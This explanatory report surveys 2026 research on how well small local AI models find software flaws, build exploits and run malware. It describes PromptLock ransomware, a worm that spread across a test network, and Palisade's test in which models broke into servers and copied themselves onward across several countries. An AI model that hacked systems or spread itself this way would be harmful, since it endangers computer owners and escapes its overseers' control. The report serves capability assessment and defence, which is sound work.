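Many benchmarks made for AI safety research test whether a model refuses a request rather than how well it writes malware. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) finds that these benchmarks often mix requests for code with requests for explanations, such as how a keystroke recorder works. A model's score on such a mix is a poor measure of how well its code would run.

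Results on ordinary programming offer some indirect evidence, because the small models mostly failed at ordinary programming. In their October study, Hortea and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 models of 0.4 to 10 billion parameters on five programming benchmarks, in which those above 3 billion were generally the most accurate and consistent. Current local models are several times larger than that. They are also newer. Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest family in three of the studies above, dates from 2024, and models of the same size have since made large gains on general benchmarks.

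A good local model of late 2026 can therefore probably write most first-tier malware nearly as well as a frontier model. Opus 4.6 already completed most of its plain runs without a retry, so a stronger model has little room to do better. This is an inference from smaller and older models. The tests give almost no basis for an estimate for the second tier.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) shows what a better comparison could look like, though it tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. The study gave the same challenges to nine models in four classes: three frontier models; Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, which fit on one GPU; Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers class as needing several GPUs; and two much larger open-weight models. The design would still need changes to show whether a model on a home computer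 could match a frontier model. The open-weight models ran on a cloud service that may have compressed them, and the frontier models ran without extended reasoning, which probably held them back.

A fair test of malware writing would run current local models on a gaming graphics card or a desktop with shared memory, compressed as they would be for home use. Researchers would need developers' cooperation to test frontier models without safeguards. Otherwise, they would have to report refusals separately from failures. Every model should have the same harness and number of attempts, and researchers should record the running time. Including frontier models from several earlier dates would let researchers estimate how many months local models lag behind.

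The tasks would have to go beyond the first tier, or most of the models might score close to 100% and the test would not measure the gap between small and frontier models. Each task could come in two versions, one stating only the goal and one listing the steps, to separate planning from coding. The researchers could score separately whether the program runs, whether it does its job on an unprotected machine, and whether it still does so on a machine with up-to-date defences and settings the model has not seen. They could run the tests on an isolated network and publish the scores without the programs.

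## Tests of small models finding and exploiting software flaws

Exploits for new flaws are the scarcest component of third-tier malware. Old exploits are easy to copy, but they fail on any machine whose owner has installed the fix. A zero-day, which is an exploit for a flaw the software's developer doesn't yet know about, can work on every machine that runs the affected version. Making one requires finding the flaw and then building the exploit. In 2026 several researchers tested how well small models find flaws, and the results were surprisingly good. Almost all tests of building exploits have used much larger models.

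### Two different jobs

The best-known test case is a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs mainly on servers. Part of its file-sharing service sets aside 128 bytes of memory for data from an incoming message but never checks whether the data will fit. A person or model can find the flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check.

Sending too much data often only crashes the machine. To take control, an attacker must make the extra data overwrite particular parts of memory with particular values. Modern systems make this difficult, for example by changing where programs sit in memory each time they start. The attacker may have to combine several flaws, and one wrong value can ruin the attempt. Anthropic says a shortage of expertise has historically limited exploit building more than any other step.

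### Eight models and one FreeBSD flaw

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented a 17-year-old software flaw that the model had found and exploited as one of its main discoveries. Within days, AISLE, a company whose business is an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, responded by showing the flawed code to eight much smaller models. Each model received a single request and had no tools. AISLE's founder, Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters.

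A second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, separated the models. It was 27 years old and much subtler, because spotting it requires working out what happens when very large numbers overflow. Fort graded the answers. These are the results for the four models closest to home-computer size:

| Model | Total parameters | FreeBSD flaw | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that recognised the FreeBSD fix |
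|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Found | B+ | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Found | F | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Found | A+ | 3 of 3 |

On the OpenBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b described the whole problem and proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. Fort concludes that the models' ability varies unpredictably from task to task, and that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE benefits if customers believe this, but Fort published the models' full answers for others to check.

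Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible general answers, but none found the method that Mythos Preview had used to fit its exploit into the limited space. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test, and no model built an exploit.

### Isolated code and false alarms

AISLE had already done much of the searching for the small models. It gave them one function and told them that the function handled data from the network, whereas Mythos Preview had started from a whole codebase. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether small models could discover the flaw on their own.

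False alarms are a more serious problem. After publication, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on the corrected code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only gpt-oss-120b was right all three times.

AISLE's eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flags all code as flawed will find every real flaw. False alarms become a bigger problem in larger projects. Suppose one file in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a model catches 80% of those files but also flags 5% of the others. In a project of 35,000 files, it would find 28 of the 35 real flaws and raise about 1,750 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its reports would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 14%.

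*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning software company Semgrep, describes a version closer to real work. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, and tested each model eight times. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, none of them correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. They mostly failed even when the researchers told them which function to examine.

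This result is weak evidence about small models, because Semgrep tested none that would fit on a gaming graphics card. It tested two models from outside the big American laboratories, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen 3.6 Plus. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best models on public sale. All five failed, so the failure had more to do with the simple request than with model size. This partly supports Fort's claim that the surrounding system is important.

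### Scanning a whole operating system

AISLE responded by testing without the isolated function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that has a cheap model examine every file of a codebase separately and then review its own findings several times. Fort ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models cost less than $100 in total.

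The program produced hundreds of findings, many of them wrong. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with help from other AI tools and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD. The maintainers confirmed some of them. One was a roughly 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in heavily studied software, though a skilled person still had to sort the results.

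However, the model that scanned the kernel was GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model of unknown size that nobody can download. Fort tried open-weight models only on individual files known to contain a flaw:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Correctly reported nothing after the fix | Found the 26-year-old error | Found a flaw in OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
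| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The change in gpt-oss-20b's results is the best evidence for AISLE's position. The model raised a false alarm on the corrected code in all three runs when given a single request, but raised none when used within the scanning program. The two gpt-oss models were released in August 2025, long before Anthropic announced the FreeBSD flaw, so they can't have learned about it in training.

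Three runs are too few to rank the models, since a model that was right half the time would score three out of three once in every eight tries. The OpenSSL column also overstates the models' ability, because AISLE had found a dozen or more flaws in that encryption software and Fort chose the one that the scanner detected most reliably. Fort expects the simple scanner to miss most of the other flaws, some of which no model found.

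### A rerun with two local models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar tested AISLE's scanner with two models that a home computer can run, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. The test covered about 50 FreeBSD files with 20,000 lines of code, including the file with the famous flaw. Those files are a plausible target for someone hunting for flaws in one part of a system.

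Both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma dismissed it, citing a length check that the code does not contain. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, described the flaw correctly in one of three reviews but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the program discarded the finding.

In further runs on that file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeats, and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the review stage. The first miss was bad luck, which shows that a single run can be misleading. Most of the work ran on a hosted service, but five of Gemma's successful repeats used a copy compressed to four bits on a local machine, so compression did no obvious harm on this task.

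The scans still produced many false alarms. Gemma's first scan ended with 30 findings, and when clearbluejar checked them all against the code, only one was a real defect, a bug that could freeze the system but was unrelated to the flaw the scan was meant to find. The scan with gpt-oss-20b ended with 21 findings and was similarly noisy.

An added stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to four. In a separate test, this stage kept the real FreeBSD flaw all five times. The stage made the lists short enough for a person to read, but that person still had to know which of the remaining findings were real. clearbluejar teaches a course on this way of working, but published the tools and results so that others could repeat the test.

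The exercise cost about $12 on the hosted service and produced 2.2 million tokens, roughly a million per scan. A home computer writing 100 tokens a second would need about three hours for one scan. The full FreeBSD kernel has about 375 times as many lines as the scanned code, so scanning it the same way would take around seven weeks. Scanning several files at once would shorten that considerably, because the machine could read the model's parameters once for all of them.

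Larger open-weight models have similar trouble with false alarms. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* reports that about 32% of the findings from Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot, were false, compared with 9% to 16% for the other models in the same setup. Kimi K3 did especially badly on the largest codebase. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one type of web flaw, at $4.29 per run. But Mythos was at a disadvantage because it was running in a product configured to look for many types of flaw at once. Users can host the open-weight model themselves, though that may mean using a server full of data-centre GPUs.

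### Where exploit building stops weaker models

Models differ much more when they have to build exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a benchmark of 898 flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the problem, so it only had to build the exploit, and it had two hours to do so.

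The researchers first switched off standard defences such as unpredictable memory layouts. They then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
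| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the group, is a predecessor of GLM-5.2 and far too large for a gaming graphics card. It refused 23 of the tasks, too few to explain its low score.

Extra time did not help a weaker model much either. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours. Leaving a model running for days on a home computer would therefore not help if it stalled early too.

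Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured where each model gets stuck. They used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, left the defences on and gave every model the official fix as a guide. A model first had to reach the flawed code and trigger the flaw. It then had to gain control inside the sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to one part of memory, and get past that barrier before it could run its own code. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs:

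| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three are open-weight models. They could nearly always reach the flawed code and sometimes trigger the flaw, but they made almost no progress after that. Lee and Brumley found that models often stalled with much of their budget left, so a larger one probably would not have fixed the problem. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's harness, but that is a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview.

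Neither benchmark included a local model, but the frontier models' scores allow a rough guess. If local models trail frontier models by the estimated 8 to 16 months, the best local model of December 2026 would at most match GPT-5.4 in ExploitGym. Without defences, it would then exploit 54 of the 898 flaws, and with defences, three. If it instead matched Opus 4.6, released in February, it would exploit 15 without defences and none with them.

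Recent progress in large open-weight models suggests this limit may not last. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3's gains came from training rather than size, so small models might improve in the same way.

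### Turning Firefox's fixes into exploits

Epoch AI's October 2026 study of GLM-5.3 shows what such a model can do against current software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before users receive the new version. During this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix to learn about a flaw that most users still have. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study, Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements to make them harder to spot.

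GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, some simple tools, the information public on that version's release date and an instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It then worked without further help. It had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October.

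*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,000 per version. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would spend well over $1,000 on the first exploit.

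For the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed more than the published fixes. It also used a separate, unpublished flaw to get around the browser's normal protections, so the work included some discovery as well as exploitation. Epoch AI reported the extra flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts against Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing.

Mythos Preview had earlier built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it was better, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and required the exploit to run code. Epoch AI counted browser versions, each of which gave the model several fixes to choose from, and required the exploit only to steal a file.

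### Why a large model sets the limit for small ones

Barry reported that GLM-5.3, which has about 700 billion parameters, was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Cyber ECI in October. Its results are a reasonable upper bound on what local models could do at that date. That bound would be too low if a small model trained specifically to build exploits had beaten the large general ones, as Outflank's did at evading Microsoft Defender. No published result shows this for browser exploits.

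Ament and colleagues don't describe trying a smaller model. Even the lighter version of their model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits per parameter, it would need 160 GB of memory, too much for a desktop with 128 GB. An attacker who could afford the largest Mac Studio could run the full GLM-5.3 at home instead of looking for a small model that does the same job.

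Small models are already useful for finding software flaws. When a program feeds them one file at a time, they can spot memory errors that people overlooked for decades, and running them repeatedly makes up for some of their unreliability. However, they are poor at judging which of their findings matter. Semgrep points out that a working exploit would settle that question, but small models are also weak at writing exploits, which makes their findings less useful. An expert attacker can sort the findings and build the exploit by hand, while a beginner would be left with a list of mostly imaginary flaws.

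Defenders are meanwhile using frontier models to find flaws before attackers do. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 found with Mythos Preview in important software. In November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. But when a fix becomes public before users receive it, attackers can use it to locate the flaw. As they learn about more flaws this way, they need a model less for finding new ones and more for building exploits. No published test has shown a local model building an exploit that works against an up-to-date browser.

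## Laboratory malware run by local models

Malware that chooses its own actions during an attack can belong in the third tier even without a new exploit. Three research teams have built such programs, each directed by an open-weight model as it ran. All three programs worked against machines that nobody was defending. Only one team also tested frontier models, so the experiments are better evidence of what local models can do than of how far they trail frontier models.

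### Ransomware that writes its own code

Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files and demands payment. ESET (2025), a security company, announced on 27 August 2025 that it had discovered the first known ransomware to use AI, which it named PromptLock. Unlike most malware, which contains finished code, PromptLock contained written instructions that it sent to a language model, and it ran the code that came back. The model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released that month.

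ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, not in a real attack, and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished. Researchers at New York University had created it and uploaded it while finishing their tests, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the file, which is common with new code.

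Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, tested the prototype with gpt-oss-20b (21 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b (117 billion). They used a Windows PC, a company server and a small industrial controller. Each held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The program started with access to the machine and had to find the sensitive files, decide what to do with them, do it and write a ransom note. Each model had ten runs on each type of machine:

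| Outcome | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs that read the chosen files' contents | 93% | 23% |
| Runs that stole files from the PC | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 90% | 100% |
| Working encryption that followed the intended standard | 1 of 8 | All |
| Runs that produced a suitable ransom note | 100% | 100% |

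The larger model did slightly better at most tasks but far worse at reading the files, because it often refused to open private documents. When it refused, the program continued without that step.

Encryption was the smaller model's most serious weakness. Criminals who sell victims their files back need to be able to decrypt them, and seven of the eight encryption programs that ran contained mistakes. Raz and colleagues think an attacker could work around most of these, but in rare cases the files might be lost for good. They conclude that this task needs a larger model. Ordinary ransomware developers can avoid the problem by testing the encryption once before release. Having a model write new code for each victim makes the malware harder to recognise but less reliable.

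Raz and colleagues left out frontier models because the companies that host them block such requests and may suspend the account, so the experiment doesn't compare local models with frontier models. The prototype didn't try to spread, gain extra privileges or avoid security software.

At the end of 2025, ESET knew of only a "handful" of other AI-driven threats. Researchers found another, CLOSEDQUORUM, in September 2026. It queries four AI models through online services, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), so it doesn't depend on a local model.

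### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Unlike PromptLock, which stayed on one machine, the worm that Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto described in June 2026 had to break into each new machine and install a copy of itself there. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, built to imitate a company's. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real companies.

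The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, with no extra training, compressed to fit on one 80 GB GPU. The researchers don't name the model. At four bits per parameter, with a quarter of the memory left free, that GPU holds about 120 billion parameters, so the model could be small enough for a gaming GPU or near the upper limit for a local model.

On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8%, but they divide 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified, rather than by all 33 machines.

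The counts are fairly trustworthy because the researchers checked separately whether the worm controlled each machine. They didn't rely on its logs alone because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure.

The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts but took control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failures at that stage, the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method, but then wrote faulty code or used a tool incorrectly. Small models made similar mistakes when researchers asked them to write malware. The worm did best at gaining higher privileges on machines it had already entered, succeeding 72% of the time. Its success rates were between 34% and 49% for attacks involving web applications, Windows privileges and stolen passwords.

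Retrying made up for much of this. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts per machine would capture 90% of the network. Even with a week, the worm captured only 70%, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using published information about the flaws that the researchers made available to it. Its model could therefore exploit a flaw it hadn't learned about in training. Finding a new flaw is much harder, but Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks use known flaws and badly configured systems.

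The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each machine took hundreds of requests to the model. A real attack might be even slower, since the worm drew on a shared pool of GPUs and an attacker might start with only one. Because of the shared pool, the main runs also didn't test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, it set up the model and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

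### How much the harness contributes

Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success largely to a harness that supplied information the model lacked. A small model may correctly identify the type of weakness in a website but fail to produce the exact commands needed to exploit it. A harness can supply those details from reference material when they become relevant. It can also record what the model has already tried and use ordinary software for routine work.

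Some of the model's apparent skill is the work of the researchers who wrote its harness. At the copying stage, the model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm's software, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

The main experiments used one model in one harness, so they don't show how much each contributed. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) varied the model and the harness separately. They gave models an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine and asked them to gain full control. Each of the 12 tasks had one planted weakness and counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three runs. In some tests, the model received a short hint about where to look.

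| Model | Plain harness | Plain harness and hints | Better harness | Better harness and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

The two smallest models, which fit easily on a gaming card, gained little from either the better harness or the hints alone. With both, they solved eight times as many tasks as before and matched GPT-4o with hints. Without the harness, hints often didn't help because the models couldn't use them.

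However, the comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4o never ran with the better harness. GPT-4o mini did, and its score without hints rose from 8% to 42%, while the small models reached only 17%. On this evidence, a good harness may help a stronger model more. But each task is worth about eight percentage points, and all the models date from 2024.

Probst and colleagues found that the small models' main difficulty was spotting the weakness. The Toronto worm was good at finding weaknesses but had more trouble exploiting them. The harnesses may explain the difference, since the worm's harness could look up known flaws for the model. The tasks also differed, and many of the Linux weaknesses take only a simple command to exploit once noticed.

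These results make the lags measured in months harder to interpret, because a skilled attacker could get more from a small model than its score in a plain harness suggests. Further training can also improve a small model's performance. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wei and colleagues in which a model with 32 billion parameters improved by over 40% after eight GPU-hours of further training on a data-centre card.

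But a better harness narrows the gap on a given date only if it helps the local model more than the frontier model, and large models also gain a lot from better harnesses. *Incalmo* (2025) reports that existing harnesses mostly failed at attacks spanning several machines, whichever model they used. Guan and colleagues note that *Incalmo*'s own harness, using large closed models, later succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks.

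The harness is a clearer advantage when the goal is to match a fixed level of performance. A frontier model's score from 2025 doesn't change, while attackers can keep improving the harness around a local model. They would need the skill to improve it, or someone willing to share a better one. The Toronto team included specialists in machine learning and security and has not published its harness, so a beginner who downloaded the same model would have only the model.

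### A model that copies itself

The third experiment is the only one with frontier models for comparison. It is the self-replication test that Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published in May 2026. A model had to break into a web server and install a working language model there. The main rates leave out refusals, and the intervals come from applying a standard formula, the Wilson method, to the counts:

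| Model | Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22–47% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20–50% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65–90% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0–8% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 was clearly better than the local model, which was clearly better than GPT-5. The tie between the local model and GPT-5.4 is much less certain, because there were so few runs that either model could really be about 20 percentage points ahead.

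Excluding refusals gives a better idea of a model's skill, provided the refused runs would have gone about as well as the rest. But counting them comes closer to what an attacker would experience with a closed model, since repeated attempts may get the account banned.

The overall rate also combines two different skills, breaking in and installing a model. Air and colleagues recorded each stage, and the results look quite different when separated:

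| Model | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4, a frontier model that was about a year old, broke into the server every time, while the local model, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 58% of its runs. Qwen3.6-27B still beat Opus 4 overall because it was better at installing a language model, which is ordinary system administration rather than hacking.

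Qwen3.6-27B had less to copy than the closed models, which installed a larger Qwen model of about 119 GB. The open-weight models also handed the installation to a second agent that began with an empty context, while each closed model did the whole job in one session. The fairest comparison with the closed models is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had to copy the same large files. It succeeded in 19% of its runs (interval 10–33%) and Opus 4 in 6% (2–18%), but the intervals overlap, and only the Qwen model used a second agent.

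The results for another pair of models are easier to interpret because both models have the same number of parameters and used the same harness and hardware. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the server in 36% of its runs and never installed a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took control in 81% of its runs and installed a working copy in 13%. Better training can evidently make a small model much better at hacking.

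Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B keep spreading from one machine to the next. From a rented server in Canada, it copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, using a different type of weakness each time. The researchers had set up the vulnerable servers and told the model where to find each one. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

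### Undefended targets

In all three experiments the targets were easier to attack than real ones. The Palisade servers each had one simple flaw, and the web application stored the password that gave access to the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. On the Toronto network every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other. On a real network, a worm would have to find the weak machines among many secure ones.

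The experiments also had no security team to respond. Guan and colleagues say their worm left obvious traces that a monitoring system could look for, and five days gives a security team a long time to notice them. The Palisade agents were faster, taking 30 to 60 minutes per copy. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure is for attacks by people, however, and copying tens of gigabytes to a new server may attract attention sooner.

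Probst and colleagues suggest a defence suited especially to attacks by small models. These models tend to repeat the same commands, so a defender could plant fake weaknesses to waste their time. The researchers have also seen decoys work against frontier models.

### What would change on a gaming card

None of the three teams reports running its experiment on a gaming card. Raz and colleagues used a server with two 45 GB data-centre GPUs. The Palisade team and Guan and colleagues used 80 GB data-centre GPUs, and Guan and colleagues also used the RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card. The RTX PRO 6000 fits in a desktop computer but costs about twice as much as an RTX 5090.

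The PromptLock result would probably carry over to a home computer with little change. The gpt-oss-20b file is already compressed and takes up 14 GB, and the researchers limited the context to about 8,000 tokens. Both fit easily on a 32 GB card. The victim's computer doesn't need a GPU, because the program contacts the model over a network.

Qwen3.6-27B is harder to predict. Speed shouldn't be a serious problem, since the RTX 5090 reads its memory almost as fast as the A100 does, but memory capacity might be. Even at four bits per parameter, the model leaves less than 19 GB of the RTX 5090's memory for the context. Air and colleagues say that runs which failed during installation had usually overflowed their context or timed out while copying files. A smaller context would make overflows more common, while a compressed model would be quicker to copy. Compression might also cause the model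 to make more mistakes in its commands, and this task allows few mistakes.

Nobody can predict how well the worm would work without knowing which model it used. If that model has around 100 billion parameters, it would need a desktop with a large shared memory, and the worm would probably spread more slowly. An attacker could also keep the model on a home computer and have the captured machines send requests to it. But this would remove one of the worm's main strengths, because defenders could stop all the copies by blocking that one computer.

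The closest test on ordinary hardware used Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs inside the Chrome browser. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) showed that Gemini Nano could complete a simulated theft of a private key without any action by the computer's user. The model comes with the browser, so the attacker wouldn't have to install one. But the operation didn't involve breaking into another machine, the step where Qwen3.6-27B failed most often. Repeating the Palisade test with Qwen3.6-27B quantized to four bits on a 32 GB card would show how much of its 33% success rate it keeps on home hardware.

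## What AI-assisted malware found in real attacks shows

Real attacks test malware against working defences, which most of the laboratory experiments left out. But investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used, and finding out what computer it ran on is even harder. When they have identified the model, the attacker has usually used it over the internet. They have not traced any of the cases below to a model on a home computer. That may reflect what attackers find convenient more than what local models can do.

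### How investigators recognise AI's work

Code written by a model often has a recognisable style. Arctic Wolf, a security company, searched several malware collections for signs of this style between February 2025 and February 2026 and found 22,331 matching files. Typical signs were tutorial-like comments, numbered steps, emoji and chatbot-style headings. Some files still contained the source references that DeepSeek's models insert when they search the web. More than half of the files that researchers reviewed by hand had names beginning with "deepseek_".

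Tutorial-style comments don't prove that AI wrote a file, because people write them too. A careful attacker can also delete them, so a search of this kind probably finds more beginners than experts. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks.

Malware that queries a model while it runs contains firmer evidence of AI use, because it has to store its instructions for the model and an address to send them to. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, built a tool called CAIRN that searches for these traces. It separates files that merely contain AI-related text from those where several signs together suggest that the malware uses a model (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*).

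The best evidence comes from the attacker's own equipment, which investigators rarely see. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one case as unusual because the attacker's development tools were still on a device the company could examine. In many incidents, AI assistance leaves nothing in the records security products collect. Sophos therefore thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

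### Why local and hosted models look alike

An open-weight model writes the same kind of code on a gaming graphics card as on a rented server or its developer's service. The finished code contains no record of the hardware the model ran on. If the attacker generated the code before the attack, the victim's network has no record of requests to the model either.

Hosted models are easier to spot when malware calls them directly, because the program usually contains the service's address and an access key, and the company running the service can keep records. Arctic Wolf found code for calling a model in about 8% of its files and access keys in about 7%. DeepSeek's source references also suggest a hosted chatbot, because a downloaded model can't search the web unless someone connects it to a search tool. A file name containing "deepseek" is less informative, because some DeepSeek models fit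 on a gaming card and others are far too large.

AI companies' threat reports have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed a year of Anthropic's threat data, points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The same data suggest that AI has let some low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. But the data cover only Claude, a closed model, so they don't show whether a local model would have helped those attackers as much.

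The published cases therefore probably undercount the use of local models, though nobody knows by how much. If many malware authors were already using local models to write code before an attack, the evidence from victims' machines might look much as it does now.

### Twelve samples out of 405

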